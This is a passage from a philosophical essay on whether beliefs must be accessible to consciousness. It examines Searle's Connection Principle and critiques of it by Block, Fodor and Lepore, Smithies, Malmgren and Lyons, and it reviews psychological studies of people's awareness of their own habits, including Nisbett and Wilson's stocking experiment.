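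So a state can meet the minimal condition, or come close to it, without its owner being aware of it. Evans's premises concern what a belief does when combined with other beliefs and desires, and do not mention awareness. Perhaps, as Stich suspected, some mechanism ensures that people can bring to mind whatever they can use this widely, but that would be a discovery about minds and would not follow from Evans's argument. Malmgren thinks that people have states that are significantly integrated with their attitudes but not consciously accessible. She does not count them as beliefs, because she holds that beliefs must be accessible to introspection and open to direct revision when a person thinks a question through.

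## The stronger claim that a belief must be open to consciousness

The chess player in version B may have a state that she can use almost anywhere and has never noticed. If wide use were enough for belief, that state would be a belief. Philosophers have offered two main arguments that a belief must also be able to reach consciousness, one based on what a state represents and the other on the demands of reason.

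### Searle's argument

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle holds that an unconscious state has a content of its own only if it is in principle accessible to consciousness. He calls this the Connection Principle. He had already argued for it in a 1990 article, which condensed a longer piece from 1989.

The argument begins with the fact that nobody thinks of a thing in every way at once. A man may take a bright dot above the horizon to be the Morning Star and deny that it is the Evening Star, although both names refer to Venus. He can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, perhaps because he knows no chemistry. Searle calls this feature of a thought its aspectual shape. The thought presents its object under one aspect and not others, and the difference matters to the thinker.

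The 1990 article has six steps. The book has an extra one near the beginning, which makes seven:

1. Some states really have content, while other things only seem to if we choose to talk that way. Water running downhill "looks for" the easiest route only in a manner of speaking. Only real content is mental.
2. Unconscious beliefs and desires have real content. When we say that a sleeping man believes that George Bush is president, we mean it literally.
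3. Every state with real content has an aspectual shape, whether or not it is conscious.
4. Facts about behaviour, or about neurons described as neurons, never fully settle what that aspectual shape is.
5. While a state is unconscious, there is nothing to it except facts about neurons.
6. So an unconscious state can have an aspectual shape only by being a possible conscious thought or experience.
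7. What exists while the state is unconscious, then, is a feature of the brain that is able to cause conscious thoughts.

Step 4 needs the most defence. Any behaviour that counts as seeking water also counts as seeking H₂O, since they are the same stuff. Asking the man whether he wants H₂O does not help, because we would also have to know what he means by the word. Searle thinks that facts about the brain do not settle the matter either. Even if a perfect brain science could tell from a man's neurons that he wanted water and not H₂O, the scientists would be relying on a law that links those neurons to that desire, because a description of neurons firing does not by itself describe a desire.

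Steps 3 to 5 now seem to contradict each other. The sleeping man's belief has an aspectual shape, but there is nothing in him at the time except neurons, which have no aspectual shape. Searle answers that the man's brain can produce a conscious thought that does have one. We likewise describe a chemical by what it can do when we call it bleach or poison. Searle admits that this is ironic, because philosophers brought dispositions into the theory of mind to get rid of consciousness, and he has made unconscious belief a disposition to have conscious thoughts. So he does not object to the idea that beliefs are habits, provided they are habits of this one kind.

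The chess player who keeps her knights could value them under the aspect of pieces shaped like a horse's head or of pieces that can jump over others. Every game she has played fits both. On Searle's view, if no thought of either kind could ever come to her, there is no fact about which she has in mind, and therefore no belief. We could give her a set in which the knights look like little towers, and if she still kept them, we could rule out the horse's head. Searle would say that such tests always leave some rival interpretation. That is probably true, but it may not matter much. If testing had narrowed the possibilities to "the piece that jumps" and "the piece that moves in an L", we would know a good deal about what she takes to be true, and many conscious beliefs about knights are hardly more precise.

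Step 6 is also open to challenge, because Searle reaches it by saying that this is the only sense we can give to an unconscious aspectual shape. Fodor and Lepore complain in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that he doesn't explain why consciousness, rather than something else, should make the difference. Ned Block, in a commentary on the 1990 article, expected most cognitive scientists to explain aspectual shape by appealing to a language of thought, an inner code in which the brain stores its information. A man could have one inner symbol for water and another for H₂O, and a desire containing the first would differ from a desire containing the second whether or not he could ever become conscious of either.

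Searle would presumably ask what makes the inner symbols mean what they do. He asks this about zombies, imaginary creatures that behave as we do but are never conscious. One could program a zombie to say that it wants water and does not want H₂O, but Searle asks what makes the zombie mean by "water" what we mean. He borrows an argument from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who claimed that no facts about a speaker's behaviour settle whether his word refers to rabbits or to stages in the lives of rabbits. Searle says that for a zombie there are no further facts, so it has no aspectual shapes and no beliefs. The question is fair, but it also applies to conscious thoughts. Searle assumes that a conscious thought about water has a definite aspect and does not explain how it comes to have one.

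*Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) answers him with the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions, which defines content without mentioning consciousness. Roughly, a thing's proper function is the job that explains why things of its kind have survived, as pumping blood explains why animals still have hearts. A state can then represent water because states of that kind have survived by helping animals find it. This theory may well give unconscious states content, but it is less obvious that it gives them an aspect, since ancestors that survived by drinking water also survived by drinking H₂O. Nobody in this dispute can easily explain aspectual shape. Perhaps that is why the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, after examining Searle's argument, thinks philosophers should take the dependence of content on consciousness more seriously than they have.

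### Blocked states and "in principle"

Under the Connection Principle, an unconscious state can have content only if it is accessible to consciousness in principle, though repression or brain damage may prevent a person from bringing it to mind. Searle calls states that are accessible in principle "shallow unconscious" and those that are not "deep unconscious", and he concludes that no deep unconscious state has content. So when a person cannot bring a state to mind, whether it can have content depends on whether what prevents her counts as a mere obstacle.

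Searle tests this claim with a thought experiment. Suppose everyone who wants water has a certain brain configuration, and scientists find some people who have it and look for water but can never become conscious of wanting any. Nothing is wrong with them; their brains are built that way. They seem to have a desire that is closed to consciousness even in principle. Searle replies that their desire is only blocked. The configuration *can* cause a conscious desire for water, he says, and we called it a desire only because we assumed it could.

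Block turned this reply against Searle with an example about pronunciation. In some dialects of English, the "ng" in "finger" is hard and the "ng" in "singer" is soft. Roughly, speakers use the soft sound in words that come from verbs ending in "ng". If you tell them that "to bling" is to look under tables and ask what to call someone who does it, they say "blinger" with a soft "ng", so they have not just memorised a list. Block conceded that this is weak evidence for a stored rule, but he needed only the possibility of one. He then imagined people who are more conscious than we are, who have the same brain state as speakers of this dialect and are aware of using the rule. They differ from us as we differ from the people who cannot feel their desire for water. By Searle's reasoning, our access to the rule is only blocked. The same story could be told about any hidden rule, so the Connection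 Principle would exclude nothing.

A defender of Searle could reply that the more conscious people do not exist, whereas people who consciously want water do. But then whether a man wants water depends on who else exists. If everyone who could consciously want water died out, the others would presumably keep walking to the well, and it would be strange to say that they no longer wanted water.

It would be better to say that the capacity belongs to the brain state itself, and to ask what would have to change for it to show. Removing an obstacle is different from building a new connection, as we saw with Stich's blocked beliefs. This distinction rules out the "ng" rule as a mental state, if our brains have no path from the rule to conscious thought. But it also rules out the desire for water in Searle's own example. The people in that example have no damage or repression, only brains built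 without the path, so their desire would be deep unconscious after all and therefore not a desire.

Chomsky (1990) also criticized the Connection Principle, in *Accessibility "in principle"*. Searle took him to object that the principle gives special authority to introspection, a sort of inner eye that each of us turns on our own mind. Searle answered that he makes no use of introspection and doubts that there is any such thing. He also thinks that people know their own conscious states rather imperfectly. His claim is about what has to exist for an unconscious state to have content. It requires that the content be able to appear in a conscious thought, but not that the thinker know she has the belief.

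### Two senses of "conscious"

Block also objected that "conscious" is ambiguous and that the argument is weak on either reading. He was using an early version of the distinction he drew in 1995 between access and phenomenal consciousness.

On the first reading, a state is conscious if the mechanisms of reasoning and speech can access it. But two states could be exactly alike in themselves and differ only in whether those mechanisms can access them. It is then unclear why only one of them should have an aspectual shape.

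On the second reading, Searle has to know that there is nothing it is like to be in the hidden states. Block doubted that Searle could know this, and gave the example of people who hear a different programme in each ear and attend to only one. They can report little about the other programme beyond such things as whether the voice is a man's or a woman's, yet it can influence how they interpret an ambiguous sentence in the programme they are following. There may be nothing it is like to understand the ignored programme, or there may be an experience that does not reach the part of the mind that produces reports.

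Searle replied that he recognises no access sense of "conscious". He uses the word for the awareness that starts when we wake and lasts until we fall into a dreamless sleep. Block had also mentioned a driver who arrives at work remembering nothing of the trip, and Searle said that such a driver is still conscious of the road at the edge of his attention, or he would crash. That sounds right, but it helps Block with the headphones, because if people can have experiences they barely notice and cannot later report, it is harder to be sure which of their states are wholly unconscious.

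The ambiguity of "conscious" also matters for belief. If the word means available for reasoning and report, the Connection Principle is close to minimal accessibility plus the ability to report. It is a distinctive requirement only if it concerns experience, and then its defenders need to explain what experience adds.

### Is any version both plausible and controversial?

Fodor and Lepore doubt that the principle is clear enough to argue about. They look for a plausible version that cognitive scientists would have to reject, and find none.

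Cognitive scientists can accept the principle on each of three readings. It may mean only that a creature with no consciousness at all could have no states with content. This may be true, but the hidden states that cognitive scientists postulate belong to creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. It may instead mean that we can conceive of any hidden state becoming conscious. Linguists can accept this too, because their theories could still be true if a pill made people aware of how they process language. Or it may mean that for every hidden state there could be a conscious one with the same content. Linguists themselves have such conscious states when they think about the rules they have proposed.

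So a controversial version has to claim that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore find this implausible. Whether a state is a belief, a doubt or a wish depends partly on its effects, and being conscious changes those effects. The change might be so great that the result would be a different kind of state rather than the same state made conscious.

Fodor and Lepore illustrate this with words on the tip of the tongue. When someone cannot quite remember a word, her wrong guesses have the right first letter and the right number of syllables more often than chance would allow. On a standard explanation, a representation of the word is active in her, but not active enough to come to mind. If the representation becomes a little more active, she remembers the word, and the representation affects what she says and thinks quite differently. Perhaps no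 event of the weaker kind could have been an event of the stronger kind, just as some whispers could not have been shouts. Fodor and Lepore concede that this objection is technical, and that they do not know whether the example is a real case. They say only that the principle is true only if there are no such cases.

I don't want to say the objection fails, but it has less force against standing beliefs than against passing events.

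González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, notices that Searle moves between two ideas, that unconscious states can *become* conscious and that they can *cause* conscious states. Step 7 requires only the second, since a belief that someone holds in her sleep only has to produce a judgment, not turn into one. That idea is controversial, because a linguist's conscious thought about a rule comes from her studies and not from the rule stored in her language system.

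The causal version also has a problem, however. González-Castán points out that a seed can cause a tree, but nobody calls a seed an unconscious tree. Similarly, if a sleeping man's belief is just some neurons that can cause a conscious thought, it is unclear why we should call it mental. González-Castán thinks that Searle sometimes treats "unconscious" like "blue" in "blue T-shirt", which is still a T-shirt, and sometimes like "false" in "false diamond", which is not a diamond. He quotes Searle's 1994 reply to Fodor and Lepore, which accepts much of the causal description: "Talk of unconscious mental states is talk of the causal powers of the system."

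A habit theorist can accept it too, since Peirce said much the same about knowing French. But she will want to know why only one sort of effect counts. The chess player's state also affects her bets, her handicaps and her view of who is winning. Searle disregards these effects because he thinks that consciousness can fix an aspect and behaviour cannot, but he has argued only that behaviour cannot.

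### Smithies on what reason demands

A theory of belief can require consciousness without accepting Searle's claim about content. Smithies (2019), in a blog post about his book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, allows that a zombie could have states that represent the world. He denies that these states would be beliefs, because they would not be subject to norms of rationality.

Suppose a woman's language system stores a rule, but she believes the rule is false because she read a bad textbook. She is not irrational, though she would be if she *believed* the rule while also believing it was false. Smithies thinks some further difference between beliefs and subdoxastic states must explain why rational requirements apply to beliefs but not to subdoxastic states.

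He explains this by treating a belief as a disposition to judge something true when one considers the question. He takes the judgment to be a conscious experience, but not the belief itself, which lasts through dreamless sleep. The judgment must also express the belief, whereas a linguist's judgment about a rule only agrees with the rule stored in her language system.

Stich would explain the difference partly by inferential integration. Beliefs normally have both of Stich's marks, so Smithies uses two variations on the Chomsky example to separate the marks. In both variations, a woman believes that if rule *r* is true, then Chomsky is mistaken.

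| | Access without integration | Integration without access |
|---|---|---|
| If she considers whether *r* is true | She judges that it is | She does not judge that it is |
| Does she tend to infer that Chomsky is mistaken? | No | Yes |
| Smithies's verdict on her | Irrational, because she ought to draw the conclusion | Irrational, because she ought not to draw it |
| Smithies's verdict on the state | It is a belief | It is not a belief |

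In the first case, her representation of *r* commits her to a conclusion, and Smithies holds that an unconscious representation that does this is a belief, however isolated. In the second case, the representation of *r* plays a role in inference but does not commit her to a conclusion, because from her perspective she has a conditional and no reason to accept its antecedent.

The second case most closely matches a habit that guides thought but can never be noticed. Suppose the chess player believes that her favourite textbook is wrong if knights are worth more than bishops. Suppose also that her hidden preference makes her stop trusting the textbook. When she asks herself whether knights are worth more, she is not inclined to say that they are. On Smithies's view, she was not justified in giving up the textbook, and her preference is not a belief.

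Something does seem to have gone wrong with her. Smithies needs the fault to lie in her inference, but the case alone does not show that it does. Someone who thinks that she does believe that knights are worth more can say that she reasons correctly from this belief and goes wrong in failing to judge what she believes. On this description, she is irrational *because* she has the belief and it does not match her conscious opinions.

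Smithies's further argument for putting it there is that a belief can justify other beliefs only because it also justifies its owner in believing that she has it. If a hidden state could justify her in believing things about the world without justifying her in believing that she was in that state, she might be justified in believing something of the form "Knights are worth more, and I have no justification for believing that knights are worth more." Smithies calls such combinations abominable and argues that nobody is ever justified in believing one.

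These combinations are not obviously impossible, though they sound terrible, because people can have misleading evidence about almost anything, including how good their evidence is. A player might have an excellent feel for the value of her pieces and also have a respected coach who wrongly tells her that her feel is worthless. There is certainly something wrong with announcing both halves of the combination, but the problem may lie only in announcing them.

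Smithies has a better reply to the suggestion that hidden states justify people's beliefs once those states have proved reliable. A reader of his post raised blindsight, in which people with brain damage can guess correctly about things they say they cannot see. The reader suggested that once such a patient learns how often he is right, his unconscious vision does give him evidence. Smithies answers that the patient's evidence is his inclination to guess that there is an X and his record of usually guessing correctly, from which he can conclude that there is probably an X. Similarly, the chess player in version C who thinks, "No, not that one," can trust the thought because such thoughts have won her games. The many-page rule behind it need not be among her reasons.

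### Malmgren's objections

Malmgren thinks that Smithies describes his two cases in too little detail for them to show much. It is unclear whether either could really occur. Smithies asks only that we be unable to rule them out by reflection, but cases that meet only that condition don't threaten the view he is attacking. A defender of Stich's two marks, access and integration, need only say that nothing could really be a belief without both, not that the two are conceptually linked.

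Malmgren's objection to the first case depends on why the woman fails to draw the conclusion. If something is interfering with her reasoning, she may well strike us as irrational, and the interference excuses her without making her right. But suppose the state is isolated by design, as the stored rules of grammar seem to be, so that she could draw the conclusion only if her mind were organised differently. Malmgren finds it implausible that rationality requires this of anyone. The verdict that the woman is irrational then looks much less secure, and Smithies needs that verdict to show that a disposition to judge is *enough* for belief.

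The same distinction applies to the second case. If something merely blocks the woman from judging that *r* is true, she may still be disposed to judge it, and then Smithies should say that she believes it. So the case has to be one in which the state cannot lead to judgment at all. It is hard to imagine a state that combines freely with her beliefs about Chomsky and linguistics but cannot lead her to an answer when she asks herself about *r*. We need to know a good deal more about her before we can rely much on our reactions to the case.

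Malmgren also doubts that belief consists of a single disposition. She argues that someone with no tendency at all to reconsider a claim in the light of evidence would hardly count as believing it, unless something was interfering. Belief might instead be a cluster of dispositions, and a believer might need only enough of them. Malmgren prefers a hybrid view, on which some dispositions are essential and a believer also needs a good number of the rest. On the cluster view, the chess player can believe that knights are worth more without being disposed to judge that they are, provided that this disposition is not essential. Her case is therefore undecided until someone says which dispositions are essential, and Malmgren herself would require access.

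Smithies also appeals to experience. He thinks there is something it is like to judge, and that judging one thing feels different from judging another. Malmgren looks for this in her own case and finds only the surprise, relief or worry that sometimes comes with a judgment. If she is right, one could keep the requirement that a believer be disposed to judge and drop the part about experience. She also asks why having a disposition should give anyone a reason to believe that she has it. A person is disposed to fall over if shot in the head, but that alone gives her no reason to believe she has this disposition. Smithies thinks beliefs are different because they are dispositions to have experiences. Malmgren cannot see how the experiences help, since he says people can know their beliefs when they are not judging anything.

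### Lyons on unconscious evidence

Smithies and his critics agree that beliefs can justify other beliefs. In *Unconscious Evidence*, Lyons asks when a belief that the person isn't consciously thinking of can do this. His test relies on the principle that an unjustified belief cannot justify anything. If such a belief is part of someone's evidence for a conclusion, then the conclusion should be less justified when the belief is unjustified.

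In one of Lyons's examples, a woman looks at the sky and thinks, "What a beautiful sunset!" She could not tell a sunset from a sunrise by its looks, but she knows that it is evening, although she is not thinking about the time. Her belief that it is evening is evidence that she is looking at a sunset, and without good reason for the first belief she would have no good reason for the second. In his other example, Lyons has left the top of his Jeep down, hears a certain sound on the roof of the house, and is immediately alarmed that the seats are getting wet. He does not consciously think about the top, but his belief that it is down is evidence for his conclusion, which would be unjustified if he had no right to that belief.

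Vision is different. The human visual system relies partly on the assumption that light comes from above to work out the shapes of things. Someone who knows nothing about vision might have good reason to doubt that light comes from above. Lyons holds that this would not make her less justified in believing what she sees, because the assumption helps to cause her belief but is not part of her evidence for it.

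Lyons concludes that the important difference is between a person's assumptions and those of some system inside her. To tell them apart, he suggests starting with any belief she is consciously thinking of. We add every belief that "doesn't like to conflict" with it, meaning that when the two clash she tends to feel uncomfortable, revise one of them, look for more evidence or make excuses. We then do the same for each added belief until there are none left to add. The resulting set contains the person's beliefs. It excludes the visual assumption that light comes from above, because someone can believe that the light in a room comes from below while her visual system still treats it as coming from above, and the clash does not trouble her. Lyons admits that "doesn't like to conflict" is a placeholder until we understand these reactions better.

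The sunset and Jeep examples are consistent with Smithies's view. The woman would immediately say that it was evening if asked, so her belief is a disposition to judge, as he requires. The examples show that a belief can be evidence without being conscious at the time, which few defenders of an accessibility condition deny. Lyons disagrees with Smithies about beliefs that a person cannot find by introspection. He thinks that people do hold some beliefs of this kind, perhaps even some that are unconscious in principle, though he finds that notion unclear.

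We can apply his test to the chess player. Suppose that she reads the textbook again and accepts that the two pieces are about equal. If she begins to hesitate over exchanges, or finds a special reason in each game to keep her knights, she is resisting the conflict between her old preference and what she has just accepted, and the preference seems to be a belief of hers. If she keeps her knights without any discomfort, the preference looks more like the visual assumption. The fact that she built up the habit over thousands of games also slightly favours the second answer, because Lyons takes slow learning from many examples to be typical of such systems, whereas a person can learn of David Bowie's death from hearing about it once. But this is only a hint, since he thinks that a person's own assumptions can also need a lot of repetition to take hold when they conflict with what she already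 believes.

Lyons's test requires the chess player's preference to react to her other beliefs, but she need never become aware of it. The set still begins with a conscious belief, though, so by this test a creature with no conscious beliefs would have no beliefs of its own. In a passage that Kriegel quotes, Searle makes a similar claim about whole creatures, that only a being that could have conscious states with content could have any states with content, alongside his claim about each unconscious state. One can accept something like the claim about creatures for belief and reject the claim about each state. A particular belief may then be closed to consciousness as long as it belongs with others that are open to it.

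## What people know about their own habits

The chess player in version B kept her knights for years without noticing the habit. The problem for the habit theory starts from the premise that real people, like her, are unaware of most of their habits and could never become aware of some. Psychologists have a fair amount of evidence on this, but much of it supports only a weaker claim.

"Unaware" can mean several things. The chess player may not have noticed that she keeps her knights. She may have noticed but wrongly think she does it because her positions happen to favour knights. Or she may be unable to discover the habit, however carefully she looks. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another, since a person who misses a habit today may notice it tomorrow, and a person who can describe her habit in detail may be wrong about its cause.

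### Acting while thinking of something else

Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave undergraduates at Texas A&M University wristwatches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing and what they were thinking about. In the smaller of two studies, 70 students did this for a day and listed one behaviour per entry. In the larger, 209 students did it for two days, averaged about 21 entries each, and could list several behaviours per entry.

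The students also reported how often they had done each thing in the past month and whether they usually did it in the same place. The researchers counted a behaviour as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and usually in the same place. By this measure, 35% of the behaviours in the smaller study and 43% in the larger were habits. In the larger study, 88% of washing, dressing and similar behaviours were habits, compared with 32% of schoolwork and 21% of cleaning.

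Two raters then judged whether each student's thoughts were about what the student was doing. They judged generously, so a student who was eating counted as thinking about eating if he thought that the bread was good, or that he ought to eat better and get back into shape.

| | Thoughts on the behaviour | Thoughts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller study, habits | 40% | 60% |
| Smaller study, other behaviour | 70% | 29% |
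| Larger study, habits | 44% | 51% |
| Larger study, other behaviour | 60% | 36% |

Some rows add up to less than 100%, mainly because the raters could not classify every entry. To check whether students' minds wandered during habits simply because the activities were easy, Wood and colleagues looked separately at watching television and driving, which were habits for some students and not for others. The students were thinking about something else 64% of the time when these activities were habits and 46% of the time when they were not.

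Later estimates of how much behaviour is habitual are similar or higher. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat performance*, put the figure at about 45% for samples that included non-students. In Rebar (2025), people described their behaviour six times a day for a week. They started 65% of their behaviours out of habit and carried out 88% habitually, and 76% matched their intentions. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which came from counting how often people repeated a behaviour in the same place.

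None of this shows that people are unaware of their habits. Wood and colleagues relied on students' reports of what they did every day and where, so they would not have counted a regularity that a student had failed to notice. Afterwards the students said which of their behaviours they considered habits, and they were more likely to include things they did often, in a stable setting and without much thought. They knew that they showered every morning, even though about half the time they were not thinking about showering while they did it. Peirce went much longer without thinking about his belief about prussic acid, and he could still report it whenever he liked.

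Researchers often measure habits by asking people about them. In *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?*, McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues (2024) had 105 people report six times a day how strong a habit their current behaviour was. This method only works if people know something about their habits, but it is less clear how much they know. *Reflecting on non-reflective action* describes a study in which people thought aloud as they answered such questions. They took public transport to university 4.7 days a week on average, yet their average scores on two general habit questionnaires were below the midpoint. They scored above it on measures of habits tied to a particular place or time. Perhaps the journey took more thought than one would expect, or perhaps people who don't attend to a habit are poor judges of how automatic it is.

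The habits recorded in these diaries also differ from the ones that matter for belief. A student can write "driving" when her watch chimes, but she can hardly write "expecting people with that accent to be rude", even if she has expected it all her life. Cognitive habits may well be harder to notice than habits of action, since they usually can't be seen, but the diaries don't measure them.

### Getting the cause wrong

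People who know they have a habit can still underestimate how much it influences what they do. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied the coffee drinking of 112 American college students. According to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*, a university news article about the research, the participants said tiredness was about twice as important as habit in making them drink coffee. They then recorded their tiredness and coffee drinking every two hours for a week. Habit turned out to be as strong an influence as tiredness.

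Mazar and Wood also created a small habit in an online experiment with 809 adults. The participants first recalled a happy, unhappy or neutral memory, then repeatedly pressed a left-hand or right-hand key. The researchers then asked them to help by doing some extra trials, and they answered by pressing one of the keys. People who had practised the key that now meant "no" were more likely to refuse than people who had practised both keys equally. The participants tended to attribute their answer to their mood, although the practice affected it much more.

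In *To break unhealthy habits, stop obsessing over willpower*, Wood and Mazar suggest that people overlook habit because it makes an unsatisfying explanation. "Because I always do" sounds like a refusal to answer. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* suggests that people may also overlook habit because it often doesn't take conscious attention, while planning often does, so they are more likely to notice when a plan has caused their behavior.

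Mazar and Wood's participants made the same mistake when offered an incentive to be accurate and when explaining *other people's* behaviour. The second result is hard to explain by poor introspection, since nobody can introspect on someone else's mind. People seem to have a general theory that moods and needs drive behaviour, and to apply it to themselves as well as to others.

The coffee drinkers underestimated habit, but they still thought it mattered about half as much as tiredness. De Houwer (2019) observes in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* that ordinary people often mention habits when asked to explain what they do. And "because I'm tired" is not always a wrong answer. A woman who took up coffee because it woke her up may be right that this is why she has the habit, even if she would have drunk a cup this morning without being tired.

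Psychologists disagree about whether habits and goals are rival causes. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* replies to an article by Wood and others, arguing that they too easily dismissed the possibility that people still pursue goals when they act out of habit. De Houwer points out that if we define a habit as a response to a stimulus in which goals play no part, it is hard to show that any behaviour is a habit. If experts can't easily tell whether a behaviour is a habit, we should not expect the coffee drinkers to judge their own behaviour reliably.

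### The stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot report what influenced their judgments. When people try, they rely on theories about what would plausibly cause such a judgment, and they are right only when the theory happens to be right.

The best-known evidence that people can be unaware of their own habits was found by accident. Nisbett and Wilson were trying, without success, to influence shoppers by changing the smell of clothes. They set up what looked like a consumer survey and asked 378 passers-by to choose the best of four nightgowns and another 52 to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The stockings were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewers asked whether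 position could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried look.

Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why position mattered, but suggested that shoppers have a habit of looking around and not choosing until they have seen everything. If so, this example is much closer than showering to what interests the habit theorist, because a habit of choosing led people to a judgment about quality, and they did not recognise its influence even when asked about it.

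In another experiment, 81 male students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then did a word-association task. Memorising the pairs doubled the rate of the answers the researchers were hoping for, such as "Tide" for a detergent, from 10% to 20%. The students explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, but their agreement does not seem to have come from insight. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number who had probably been influenced.

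People also reported influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the effect. A similar share of those who had not read it predicted that it would. The students who had read the description seem to have been no better able than the others to judge its effect on them, as we would expect if both groups were using the same theory about what makes a scene moving.

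It is uncertain how far this generalises, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admitted this, and also that they had been no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect. They also relied on older experiments in which people seemed to change their attitudes without noticing. In one common method, people write an essay against their own opinion and are expected to move towards the essay's view if they felt free to refuse. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, tested this method in many laboratories and did not replicate the expected effect. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, discuss what to conclude from such a failure. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment does not depend on this method,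 but the failure should at least make us careful about saying that people overlook a change if we are no longer sure when it happens.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. Someone might know how she compared the stockings, what she felt for and when she made up her mind, without knowing that their position had affected her. This seems right as a defence of introspection, but it does little to show that people can know their own habits by introspection. A habit is a standing cause of decisions, so introspection misses it if it reveals only the process of deciding.

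*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes Nisbett and Wilson's article as perhaps the most cited in recent work on consciousness, but notes that no experimental research programme was continuing it. There is therefore less evidence than the article's fame suggests. The evidence also comes from people who had only a moment to answer an interviewer, rather than a week to try to find the answer.

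### Letter strings and hidden rules

Arthur Reber's experiments on artificial grammars come closer to testing what people are *able* to find out. In *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967), Reber had people memorise strings of letters without telling them that the strings followed rules about which letters could follow which. He then told them that there were rules, and asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed them. People did much better than chance but could not say what the rules were.

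This resembles Stich's example of grammar, but Reber had the advantage of knowing exactly what there was to learn, because he had written the rules himself. If people had learned his rules but could not state them, they had a cognitive habit whose workings they could not identify even when they tried.

Other psychologists doubted that people had learned the rules at all. In 1984, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey asked people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong. The marks implied crude, partly mistaken rules, but those rules were good enough to account for how well people sorted the strings. In 1990, Perruchet and Pacteau found that people who had studied only pairs of letters could judge whole strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. So Reber's participants may mostly have learned which letters tend to go together, and people can often report some of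 that.

Reber and his colleagues replied that someone who is told to mark a letter may be guessing at a reason for a judgment she has already made. This is Nisbett and Wilson's worry again, and it is hard to rule out. But the dispute shows how easily an experimenter can underestimate what people know by asking for the wrong thing. If Reber asks for his rules, a participant who has learned only some common letter pairs will have nothing to report, even though she can access everything she has learned.

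Version C of the chess player may involve the same mistake. We supposed that a program could predict her choices with a rule many pages long, but she need not be guided by that rule. She might have a dozen simpler preferences, about clocks and pawns and opponents who have just blundered, which together produce a pattern that takes many pages to describe. She might notice any of these preferences even though she could never grasp the whole pattern.

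### Predicting one's own score

Research on implicit attitudes is the clearest case of psychologists finding more awareness than they expected. The usual measure is the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people sort faces and words under different pairings. Someone who sorts faster when faces from one social group share a key with pleasant words is scored as favouring that group. Because the scores often differ from the attitudes people report, many psychologists concluded that the test was measuring unconscious attitudes.

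In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*, Hahn, Judd and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their scores on tests of their implicit attitudes toward five social groups. People were surprisingly good at predicting the pattern of their own results. These attitudes may or may not be beliefs, but they had been a standard example of mental states that people cannot detect in themselves.

A person might make such a prediction by noticing a slight reaction to the faces, or by inferring her score from what she knows about people of her age and background. Morris and Kurdi (2023) tried to separate these possibilities in eight studies with about 8,000 participants. People could predict their scores on a wide range of topics, and were far more accurate than observers who knew only their demographic details. But their accuracy varied a great deal by person and topic, and inference from cues such as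 their openly stated attitudes explained part of that accuracy. Morris and Kurdi concluded that both introspection and inference were probably involved.

The prediction studies show that a mismatch between what people say about themselves and what a test measures is poor evidence that they cannot detect what the test measures. They do not show that the shoppers could have detected the effect of position if asked in a better way, since the shoppers denied the effect even when asked about it directly.

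### Learning one's beliefs by interpretation

So far, people have seemed to know their habits less well than their ordinary beliefs. A shopper may not know why she prefers a pair of stockings, but surely she knows that she thinks it is the best. Some philosophers deny that the difference is so great, because they think people learn even their ordinary beliefs by interpreting themselves.

Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people are directly aware of what they perceive, feel and imagine, including the words they say silently to themselves, but not of what they believe. On his view, a person learns what she believes by interpreting these experiences, together with her behaviour and circumstances, using the same ability she uses to work out what other people believe. She does this so quickly that she thinks she is observing the belief directly. When the sentence "Trenton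 is the capital" goes through her head, she takes it to express her own belief, much as she would take it to express a friend's belief if the friend said it aloud.

Mandelbaum (2010), in *The Architecture of Belief*, puts more weight on behaviour. He claims that introspection gives us no access to our beliefs, and that we learn about them by observing what we do. He needs this claim because his main thesis is that nobody can consider a proposition without believing it. On that view, a reader who considers whether Ronald McDonald was president believes that he was, at least to begin with. It doesn't feel that way, which would be evidence against the thesis if introspection were a good guide to belief. Mandelbaum expects his theory to turn out false, as he thinks theories of this kind generally do. His claim about introspection could still be true, but people who find the main thesis incredible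 have one less reason to accept that claim.

Nisbett and Wilson's experiments lend these views some support. People theorising about themselves can feel as if they are reporting what they find, so the feeling of direct access is weak evidence that they have it. But most of the subjects' mistakes were about causes. The shoppers were wrong about why they had chosen a pair of stockings, but nothing suggests they were wrong about which pair they thought was best.

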